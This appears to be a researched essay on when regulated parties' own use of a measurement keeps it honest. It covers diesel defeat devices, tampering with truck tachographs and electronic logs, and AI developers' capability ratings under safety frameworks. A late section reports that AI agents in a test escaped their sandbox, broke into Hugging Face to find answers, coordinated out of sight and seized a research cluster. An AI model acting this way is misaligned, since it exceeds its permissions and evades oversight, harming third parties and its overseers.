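Contag and colleagues examined the software. Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had documented what each part of the code did, and some of these documents were circulating among enthusiasts who modify cars. Volkswagen's test-recognition function appeared in the documents as an "acoustic condition". The Fiat documents had more explicit labels for two sets of instructions, "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". The researchers could not be certain the documents were authentic, but they checked that important parts matched the code.

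They then wrote a program that searched for code comparing a car's time and distance with upper and lower limits. If a published test schedule fitted between those limits, the code was probably there to recognise that test. The program successfully analysed 924 software files, mostly from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts' sites. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, and 333 of those had at least one test schedule switched on.

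These numbers do not mean that 44 percent of Volkswagen's cars had a defeat device, because the files were not a random sample and some models had many versions. Finding code that recognises a test is also weaker evidence than seeing what the code then does. The researchers confirmed that the code changed the settings for exhaust recirculation in 247 files. They did not automatically check its effects on other systems, and their program could not find timers like Fiat's.

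As far as Contag and colleagues could tell, Bosch wrote all the code and carmakers adjusted its settings for each model. Volkswagen used versions of the same function for eight years in more than a dozen models, so it probably took little extra work to falsify test results in another model while keeping its sensor readings correct.

The software in every car contained evidence of the cheating, yet Volkswagen kept refining the function that detected emissions tests. The versions with the steering check date from December 2014, when California was already investigating. Such evidence deters misreporting only if someone is likely to look for it, and regulators were testing exhaust rather than reading code.

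### Relying on an input and relying on a result

Volkswagen's engines could not have run properly on false readings of temperature, air flow or speed, so the company's need for a working car protected those readings, as the argument behind the use test predicts. That need did not protect the test result, because the engine would have run exactly as before if the certificate had given a figure ten times higher.

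In the earlier bank model's terms, *k*, the cost of acting on a wrong figure, was high for the sensor readings and zero for the certified emissions. Volkswagen needed a certificate to sell the cars, but a misleading one served that purpose as well as an accurate one.

Accurate sensors even helped the company mislead regulators, and more accurate ones would have made the deception more reliable. If a car had measured the distance it had travelled inaccurately, the software might have failed to recognize a test and left the engine in its dirtier mode.

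The same mistake is possible with other shared measurements. A bank may keep accurate records of a borrower's income because it needs them to decide what interest to charge, but it can still use those records to calculate a probability of default that is too low. A supervisor should therefore check whether the owner acts on the reported figure itself, not only whether that figure comes from data the owner uses.

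Volkswagen's case also differs from the shopkeeper's second set of books because the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, and the car was clean during the test. The result was false only as a guide to how clean the car would be in ordinary use. Repeating the test, which exposed the invented readings in Gujarat, would have given the same result here. The inspector had to measure the car in conditions that its software did not recognise as a test. The same problem arises with any test that its subject can identify, including tests of AI models.

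### Owners who falsify the engine's signals

Some truck owners do falsify the signals that go to the engine computer. Modern diesel trucks inject urea into the exhaust, and many are designed to lose power if the fluid runs out or the equipment fails. An owner can fit a device called an emulator that imitates the signals of a working system. The truck then keeps full power without using any fluid.

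Suppose a truck burns 36,000 litres of diesel a year and needs 5 percent as much urea fluid, at €0.50 a litre. Running without the fluid saves the owner €900 a year, plus the cost of exhaust system repairs, which can be much higher.

The loss of power is meant to make owners need a working exhaust system. Like the use test, it ties something the regulator cares about to something the regulated party cares about. An emulator breaks that connection by sending the engine computer false signals. The computer acts on them, but the owner loses nothing, because the engine pulls a load just as well with dirty exhaust. A false fuel pressure reading, by contrast, could make the engine run badly.

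Tampering is common among diesel pickup trucks. In November 2020 the EPA estimated that owners had removed or disabled the emissions controls on more than 550,000 of them over about ten years, roughly 15 percent of the diesel pickups originally built with such controls. The agency expected the tampered trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx over their lifetimes.

This figure covers more than emulators, because many owners remove the equipment and reprogram the engine computer to run without it. The EPA based its estimate on evidence from its enforcement cases, not on a random sample of trucks, so the true share may be higher or lower. The estimate is also weak evidence about heavy goods vehicles, whose owners have different costs and face different inspections.

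### High emissions without a proven defeat device

After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. The carmakers did not deny that their emissions controls worked less in some conditions, but said the law allowed this, for example to protect the engine.

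Both Europe and the United States allowed the exemptions, but the US rules required more of carmakers that claimed them. A manufacturer had to give the EPA a list of every device that could alter the emissions controls, with the readings each one responded to and a justification (ICCT 2016, a briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation). Such a list helps a regulator judge the devices a company declares, but it is less useful if the company is willing to leave one out.

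An English court had already found that Volkswagen's software was a defeat device. In October 2025 a trial opened in England over whether diesels from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën also had defeat devices. The trial was part of litigation by about 1.6 million claimants against many manufacturers. On 10 July 2026 the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the allegations about the 20 sample vehicles.

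The outcome depended on the definition of a defeat device. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), explains that to count as a defeat device, a device must sense test conditions and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better in the test than elsewhere. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides had agreed that the laboratory limit did not apply to the cars outside the laboratory.

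Two devices met this definition. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling in the same litigation, describes how they worked:

- A device in a Mercedes controlled the temperature of the engine's coolant. It operated in the range of conditions used for the European test, on a timer that ran slightly longer than the test did.
- Some Peugeot and Citroën cars injected the main dose of fuel in two parts, mostly to reduce noise and soot. The conditions for doing so coincided with the motorway part of the test. In a road test, the device operated for one second.

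Cockerill found that the Mercedes device recognised the test but did not make the emissions controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). A car can therefore contain an unlawful device that makes no measurable difference to its emissions, while another car can pollute heavily on the road without such a device.

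Cockerill also set out what she would have found under the claimants' broader definition of a prohibited device. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 vehicles would then have had one. Their law firm, Leigh Day (2026), says she declined to follow several important rulings of the EU's highest court, so the same software may be lawful in England and unlawful in much of Europe.

The High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly. Constable had meanwhile postponed the damages trial for every manufacturer except Mercedes. In November, Mercedes told the court that it owed its customers nothing because they had lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate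 Customers Nothing*.

### Fuel use recorded in ordinary driving

Europe was already preparing to test emissions on the road before the scandal. ICCT (2014) drew most of its European data from members of a European Commission working group that was adding road tests to the approval rules. The EU has gone further for fuel use, requiring new cars since 2021 to record how much fuel they use and how far they travel over their whole lives. Manufacturers and inspection centres collect the totals. Because the recording is continuous, software can't make a car run more cleanly only while it is being measured.

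In its first report on the data, in March 2024, the Commission compared these records with the certified figures for cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7 percent more carbon dioxide than certified, and diesels 18.1 percent more. The carbon dioxide a car emits is proportional to the fuel it burns, so the gaps in fuel consumption were about the same. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, emitted about 3.5 times their certified figure.

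A gap of this kind can arise without cheating, because drivers use heating and air conditioning, carry luggage, and accelerate harder than the test requires. For plug-in hybrids, the certified figure also depends on an assumption about how often people charge them. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometre on fuel and none from its exhaust on battery power. If the rules assume that drivers use the battery for 80 percent of their distance, the certified figure is 30 grams. If they actually use it for 30 percent, the car emits 105 grams, which is 3.5 times as much. The maker has followed the rules and reported every reading honestly, but the rules assumed too much battery use.

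Regulators can look for misreporting by comparing similar cars. If small petrol cars from nine makers use about 20 percent more fuel than their certificates state, the test is probably too gentle. If the tenth maker's cars use 45 percent more, that maker deserves an investigation, though its customers may just spend more time on motorways. The lifetime totals can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record how the engine behaved minute by minute.

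Fuel records have a protection that Volkswagen's NOx figures lacked, because drivers who keep their receipts can compare the litres they bought with the litres the car recorded. If a manufacturer made its cars record 20 percent too little fuel, customers might notice. The rules allow an error of up to 5 percent, so a smaller bias could escape attention.

The manufacturers have also had little to gain from falsifying the records, since the EU has used the certified figures to judge whether they met their carbon dioxide targets. The records may be accurate for the same reason that German banks' risk estimates were accurate when those estimates did not set capital requirements. That reason will no longer apply if the EU bases fines on the records.

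Recording fuel consumption would not have caught Volkswagen, because the settings its cars used on the road could save fuel while increasing NOx. The EU's Euro 7 rules, adopted in 2024, therefore also require vehicles to monitor their exhaust emissions. Few drivers will have a reason to check those readings, and a truck owner with an emulator already has a reason to falsify them.

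## Tachographs and electronic logs: records of drivers' hours

Volkswagen's engines needed accurate sensor readings to run, but a truck can deliver its load on time even if the record of its driver's hours is false. Tachographs in Europe and electronic logging devices in the United States record those hours. Hauliers use the data to plan trips and manage drivers, and inspectors use it to check that drivers have rested.

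### How a tachograph records a driver's day

As a truck moves, a motion sensor on the gearbox sends pulses to a recording unit in the cab. The unit counts the pulses to calculate speed and distance, and logs the time as driving. It also records the driver's activities on a personal card, which the driver takes from truck to truck, so changing vehicles doesn't reset the hours. Encryption protects the link between the sensor and the unit, and approved workshops seal and calibrate the equipment.

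The main EU limits are:

- a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving
- nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours twice a week
- 56 hours of driving in a week and 90 in any two weeks
- normally 11 hours of rest a day and 45 hours a week, with some shorter rests allowed.

The tachograph detects driving automatically, but when the truck is parked, the driver has to select "rest" or "other work". A driver who spends an hour unloading can record it as rest without tampering with the equipment. National authorities told the European Commission that this often happens, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024), which covers 2021 and 2022.

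### Running a fleet with a false record

A planner can use tachograph data to see which drivers have enough time left for another load. But in *Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations*, Vellido, Fdez-Olivares and Pérez (2023) write that planners often look after many drivers and lack time to analyse the data, and that firms have become used to paying penalties instead of preventing offences.

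Hauliers can also track their trucks without the tachograph. Suppose a driver covers 900 km in 12 hours, and a magnet on the motion sensor blocks the pulses for three of those hours. The tachograph shows nine hours of driving, 675 km and three hours of rest. The planner can still phone the driver, follow the truck by satellite and read the arrival time on the delivery note. These sources also allow the planner to work out how long the driver really drove.

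A haulier can easily keep a false tachograph record separate from the record it uses to run its business, because it already has the second one for ordinary business reasons. The false record may still cause some trouble. In many trucks the speedometer gets its signal from the tachograph, so a magnet that disrupts the tachograph can also stop the speedometer, but a driver can check their speed on a phone instead.

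Pay need not depend on the tachograph either. The European Commission reports that some firms paid drivers a flat rate for time that they did not record as "other work". Such a firm's wage records differ from its tachograph records, and an inspector who visits the office may find the discrepancy. Satellite positions, fuel receipts and delivery notes can also expose a false tachograph record. This may partly explain why inspectors found 3.8 offences per 100 working days checked at firms' premises in 2021–22, compared with 2.1 at the roadside, though they may also have visited the firms they suspected most.

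In the United States, much of the operational use of electronic logs came after the law required them. Once firms had to buy logging devices, they built wider tracking of their drivers on top of them, according to the LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*. The use test assumes the opposite order, in which a business already needs a measurement and the regulator can then use it too.

### What European inspectors find

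EU countries report their inspections every two years. The table combines figures from the European Commission's 2024 report, its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), and the European Parliament's *Road transport* (2018), which summarizes an earlier report. The last column is an approximate calculation from the others.

| Period | Working days checked | Offences found | Share involving recording equipment | Equipment offences per 1,000 days checked |
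|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 131.7 million | 3.46 million | 11% | 2.9 |
| 2017–18 | 125.7 million | 3.41 million | 12% | 3.3 |
| 2019–20 | 108.9 million | 2.25 million | 9% | 1.9 |
| 2021–22 | 111.7 million | 3.03 million | 12% | 3.3 |

Equipment offences rose sharply between the last two periods, but only back to their 2017–18 level. They also include faulty equipment, so they don't measure deliberate manipulation alone. The 2015–16 report, which mentions manipulation separately, found that it had risen relative to other offences at the roadside.

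Hauliers can also hide records instead of falsifying them. In 2015–16, offences involving incomplete or incorrect records of driving time rose from 17 to 24 percent of the total. Inspectors suggested that low fines were partly responsible, because a driver who had driven too long could pay less by losing the record than by showing it. Since 2017 the EU has classed missing records as a very serious offence, yet the share of record offences has remained at 26 or 27 percent.

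Police campaigns give a more direct count of manipulation. ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, coordinates checks that last about a week.

| Campaign | Trucks checked | Manipulated digital tachographs | Per 10,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 206,304 | 321 | 16 |
| February 2021 | 240,924 | 796 | 33 |
| February 2022 | 210,365 | 537 | 26 |
| Mid-2022 | 427,105 | 454 | 11 |

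The first two rows come from ROADPOL (2021) and the third from trans.info's *Roadpol* (2022). In the last row, the number of manipulations comes from trans.info (2022) and the number of trucks from ROADPOL's *120.000 Violations Marked At*. Some campaigns also checked buses, so the rates may be slightly too high.

The counts of manipulation have not risen steadily, although ROADPOL officials have repeatedly said that it grows every year. ROADPOL (2024) reported that a later campaign found deliberate manipulation only "in isolated cases".

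None of these figures shows how common manipulation is. In February 2022 the police found manipulation in about 0.26 percent of the trucks they checked. If they noticed only one case in ten, the true share among those trucks was 2.6 percent. But if they tended to stop trucks that looked suspicious, the share among all trucks was lower than that. Nobody knows how many cases the police missed or how much their choice of trucks affected the result.

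The figures also depend on how thoroughly inspectors check. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the number of EU officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analysing them fell from 13,031 to 8,336. The February 2022 campaign also found 5,520 tachographs that drivers had not managed properly, ten times the number of manipulations it found. Some of those drivers had probably forgotten to change a setting, while others were hiding work.

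### Smart tachographs

The EU has required smart tachographs in new trucks since June 2019. Their satellite receivers let them compare the truck's movement with the pulses from the motion sensor. If a magnet blocks the pulses while the satellite position keeps changing, the tachograph records a conflict. It also stores the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. A newer version, in new trucks since August 2023, records border crossings and checks that satellite signals are genuine.

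An inspector can read some of these warnings by short-range radio while the truck is moving, and then decide whether to stop it.

Smart tachographs add position data to the official record, which makes it harder to keep that record separate from the haulier's own tracking data. In the earlier example, the haulier could follow the truck by satellite while the inspector saw three hours of rest. To hide that driving from a smart tachograph, the driver has to defeat both the sensor and the satellite receiver. But a satellite position can't show whether the driver of a parked truck is sleeping or unloading it, or whether the person at the wheel is using someone else's card.

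Inspections have not yet shown how much the new equipment helps. The rate of equipment offences in 2021–22 was no lower than before smart tachographs, but many trucks still had older models, and better equipment can also help inspectors find more cheating. The European Labour Authority's *97 infringements detected during joint road transport checks* describes a Belgian check that included smart tachographs and covered 168 vehicles, but the 97 offences were of all kinds, including technical defects and unpaid taxes.

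### The US switch from paper to electronic logs

Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded federal limits on working hours since the 1930s. The current rules allow at most 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. Many drivers used to keep their own paper logs, which were easy to falsify. The government began requiring nearly all of them to use an electronic device connected to the engine on 18 December 2017, and began enforcing the rule strictly on 1 April 2018.

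Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the electronic logging rule using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest hauliers had installed logging devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. Scott and colleagues could therefore compare small firms with large ones to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in trucking.

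Drivers' logs became much more compliant. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the rule took effect and by more than 50 percent under strict enforcement. These violations included false logs, missing logs and driving beyond the daily limit. Among drivers who owned and ran a single truck, the share of inspections that found such a violation fell from 10.6 to 8.0 and then 6.0 percent.

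A fall in violations could mean that drivers worked shorter hours or that they found better ways to hide long ones. Freight prices provide some evidence of shorter hours. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD mandate affected trucking prices* describes research finding that hauliers used to drive more when prices were high, and that the rule reduced their ability to do so. This suggests that some firms had scheduled work by the hours their drivers could really drive, whatever the paper logs showed.

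Large firms had few violations even before the rule. Overdrive's *Study* puts their rate at 0.85 percent of inspections before it and 0.75 percent after. They also gain more from accurate logs, because a manager with hundreds of drivers can't watch them all, while a driver who owns one truck already knows how long the day was. The large firms' low rate fits the argument that reliance encourages honest records, but it is weak evidence. These firms may also have complied because they had more to lose in a lawsuit, or because they could swap drivers and trailers when a delivery ran late.

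### Faster driving and the dispute over crashes

Most of these drivers earn more when they cover more distance. Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and used to drive 12 hours a day at 60 miles an hour, earning $432. With an honest log and an 11-hour limit, the driver earns $396 at the same speed. To earn $432 again, the driver has to average about 65 miles an hour.

Many drivers apparently sped up. Among single-truck firms, inspectors recorded an average of 356 unsafe driving violations a week in the first eight months of 2018, up from 248 in the same months of 2017. This was a change in the driving itself, and it let drivers cover more distance in hours they recorded honestly. The regulator wanted them to work shorter hours but not to drive faster.

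Overdrive gives figures by firm size from the researchers' 2019 working paper, in a table that compares the months before the rule with the period of strict enforcement.

| Trucks in the firm | Crashes a week before | Crashes a week after | Change in unsafe driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 160 | +35% |
| 2–6 | 242 | 247 | +17.5% |
| 7–20 | 254 | 261 | +11% |
| 21–100 | 373 | 369 | +14% |
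| 101–1,000 | 374 | 361 | +6% |
| Over 1,000 | 244 | 240 | +12% |

Crashes rose slightly among firms with up to 20 trucks and fell slightly among larger ones. A comparison of the same months in 2017 and 2018 shows a bigger rise of 11.6 percent for single-truck firms. This comparison avoids setting summer against winter, but it includes the early months when enforcement was light.

Overdrive objected that the study did not measure how many miles trucks drove or who was at fault in the crashes. Scott and colleagues tried to account for traffic using the total volume of freight, the number of registered firms and the number of inspections, but these figures don't show how far the small firms drove. If those firms carried a larger share of the freight in 2018, they could have had more crashes without driving any worse.

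The evidence on speeding is also disputed. Steve Bryan, the head of a trucking data firm, told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically from the eight months before strict enforcement to the eight months after. He thought this was because many logging devices came with systems that also reported a truck's speed to the office. Those reports could restrain an employee, but not someone who drives alone and has no office. This difference doesn't fully resolve the conflict, since the working paper found more unsafe driving violations in firms of every size. The two analyses covered different months, and Bryan counted only speeding.

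Scott and colleagues concluded only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to large firms' and "may have increased". The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. That is about 35 a week, or 2 percent of the roughly 1,700 weekly crashes in the study. Ordinary variation could easily hide a reduction that small over a few months, so the absence of a fall is less surprising than it looks.

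Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reports that the working paper also offers a reason why shorter hours might prevent few crashes. Drivers who exceeded the limit knew they would be in serious legal trouble if they crashed, so they had reason to be extra careful.

### Logging devices that allow changes

Electronic logs were harder to falsify than paper ones, but some companies began to supply devices that made falsification easy again. US manufacturers certify their own devices, and hauliers choose which one to buy. A supplier that refuses to alter a record may therefore lose customers, as strict pollution auditors could in Gujarat.

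The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) says that "bad actors" used fraudulent devices to break the hours rules. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the department's truck safety agency, the FMCSA, announced stricter vetting of devices in December 2025 but did not require independent certification. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) explains that since 1 April 2026, inspectors have ordered drivers off the road if they find a false log caused by device tampering.

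Inspectors across North America looked specifically for tampering between 12 and 14 May 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking (2026) reports that they issued 146 such orders, and FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) gives the total number of inspections as 54,575. The resulting rate, about 0.27 percent, is close to the European police figure for February 2022 and is an equally poor guide to how common tampering is.

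The inspectors' association then compared the safety records of US hauliers and found that those whose drivers it had caught tampering with logs had a crash rate 55.7 percent higher than the others (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). Long hours may have caused some of those crashes, but firms that tamper with their logs may also neglect brake maintenance. The association warned that its study had found only a correlation.

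In November 2026 the FMCSA removed 133 devices from its list of registered products. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the head of the agency had watched a driver in a parked truck demonstrate how a device's provider could reset the driver's record. A provider that can do this remotely spares the driver from tampering with the truck and leaves nothing on it for an inspector to find.

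Removing a device from the list may leave its software on the market. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms. A haulier could therefore replace a banned device with one that has the same flaw. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, which represents hauliers, now wants independent certification and closer oversight of providers. Honest hauliers have a commercial reason to support this, since they lose business to competitors whose drivers work illegal hours.

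## AI developers' classifications of their own models

No instrument can detect whether an AI model is dangerous the way a tachograph detects whether a truck is moving, so the model's developer has to run tests, interpret the results and decide which level of the developer's own safety rules the model has reached. The developer uses this *capability classification* to decide how to guard the model, and outsiders use it to judge which safeguards the developer owes them. A developer that rates its model too low avoids delay and expense, but may leave its own computers exposed to a model that can break into them.

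### From test results to safeguards

A developer's *safety framework* is its published set of rules linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. For cybersecurity they are:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
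|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model, prevent misuse before release, and guard against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

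*Misalignment* here means a model acting against the intentions of the people who built or use it.

OpenAI classifies a model in four steps:

1. Testers give the model the best available tools and use a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker may find a way past refusals.
2. They compare its scores with thresholds that OpenAI chose in advance.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has reached a level or needs deeper testing.
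4. The group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The scores inform the group's judgement but don't settle it, and they depend on scoring choices. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 60 multiple-choice questions on practical problems in making biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, Astra scored 63 percent, well below the threshold of 80 percent. But it had declined to answer some questions fully, and OpenAI counts such refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90 percent. A developer that wanted a lower rating could have used the 63 percent without falsifying any data.

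After classifying a model, a developer can limit who gets its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gives approved security workers fuller access to Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested Astra on requests to write a working demonstration of a software flaw, it completed 2.4 percent under ordinary settings and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

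Such safeguards can irritate customers, which gives a developer a commercial reason to prefer a lower risk classification. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law identifies these developers partly by the computing power they use for training. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

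SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a developer for breaking its own rules or misdescribing its compliance, but weakening the rules is not in itself a violation.

OpenAI has two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and designates it as its framework for SB 53, the California law. The highest cybersecurity tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same definition as the Critical tier in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the table defining it omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI could therefore break its public promise to halt without clearly breaking SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework*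 does cover smaller disasters, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: agreement on the level, dispute over the safeguards

On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out. A developer trying to understate its model's abilities could have used the same uncertainty to justify a lower rating.

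The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but that the model had not shown this ability. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

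The wording supports the watchdog's reading, though not conclusively. OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk from a model rated High. But its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, without limiting this to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses is absent. However, it clarified its interpretation only in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it already had a product to release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

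California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, Nolan reported.

OpenAI accepted the higher level but interpreted the resulting duties narrowly, which has much the same effect as changing the rule. Repeating the hacking tests might have confirmed the classification, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI owed the additional safeguards.

### The Hugging Face intrusion: a model without a Critical rating

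In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards turned down. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that OpenAI had rated High, also took part.

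Several outside experts thought the models had reached Critical, according to Nolan's July 2026 article in Fortune. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he thought the classification could be disputed, because the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these attacks qualified.

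OpenAI's later account leaves other doubts about a Critical rating. The agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board and achieved more together than any could have alone, so a judge would have to decide whether to rate one agent or the whole group. They also began the Hugging Face attack with login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, which is easier than breaking into a well-protected system. But a model can also qualify as Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. The agents did something close to this, and they also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The case for a Critical rating was therefore strong but not conclusive.

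OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models had reached the Critical level. When it later classified Astra as Critical, it said Astra was the first model it had given that rating, so the research model had not received it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI locked away the research model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and later deactivated the model.

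The decision not to release the research model does not fully explain the missing rating. OpenAI's framework also covers important agents that it uses only internally, and Critical safeguards apply during development. Outsiders would have struggled to notice the omission without the intrusion, because they had no published classification to check and did not know the model existed.

OpenAI also had a strong operational reason to know what these agents could do, because they ran on its own systems. The agents began leaving messages for each other in May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, about a week after the worst of it. Relying on a measurement did not ensure that the company made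 it in time, although the damage led to much more careful monitoring.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the intrusion. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

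In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company also said it would revise its safety framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called a rewrite.

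Only part of this burden came from Astra's rating. OpenAI had begun the two-week pause in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Because of the 7 August finding, it tightened security for Astra and extended monitoring beyond the model's training and tests to everything it did with software tools.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical. Two days later the company released it at that level, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

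### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks. The score was weak evidence because Astra may have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

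The most persuasive tests involved real software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into greater control within 12 hours.

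Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the Critical definition depends on well-protected targets, a company looking for a reason to choose High could have emphasised these failures. OpenAI published them and still rated Astra Critical.

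### The rules in force when OpenAI released Astra

The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* still seems to have applied when OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September, because the announcement linked the framework's name to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it apparently released Astra before doing so.

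The missing update matters because the 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, had pointed out this gap. OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had written a standard, but it was free to decide what that standard would be. In August and September the company described new safeguards in several announcements, and its own advisory group and management then judged them sufficient for release.

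Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends partly on when the promise took effect. OpenAI paused some Astra work after 7 August but continued other work under tighter controls. If the duty to halt began only when OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, the new safeguards were already in place and it had nothing left to halt. But in February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. Under that rule, Astra became Critical on 7 August, and the framework required a wider halt than OpenAI carried out, unless the controls it announced that day already counted as a Critical standard.

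### Exposure or discretion

OpenAI's high ratings may support the argument behind the use test. Its own agents had taken control of one of its research clusters, so it had good reason to want an accurate assessment of the next model. It delayed training, paid for monitoring and chose a Critical rating despite some evidence for a lower one. Much of this spending protected internal systems that customers don't see, so OpenAI probably didn't spend the money for publicity.

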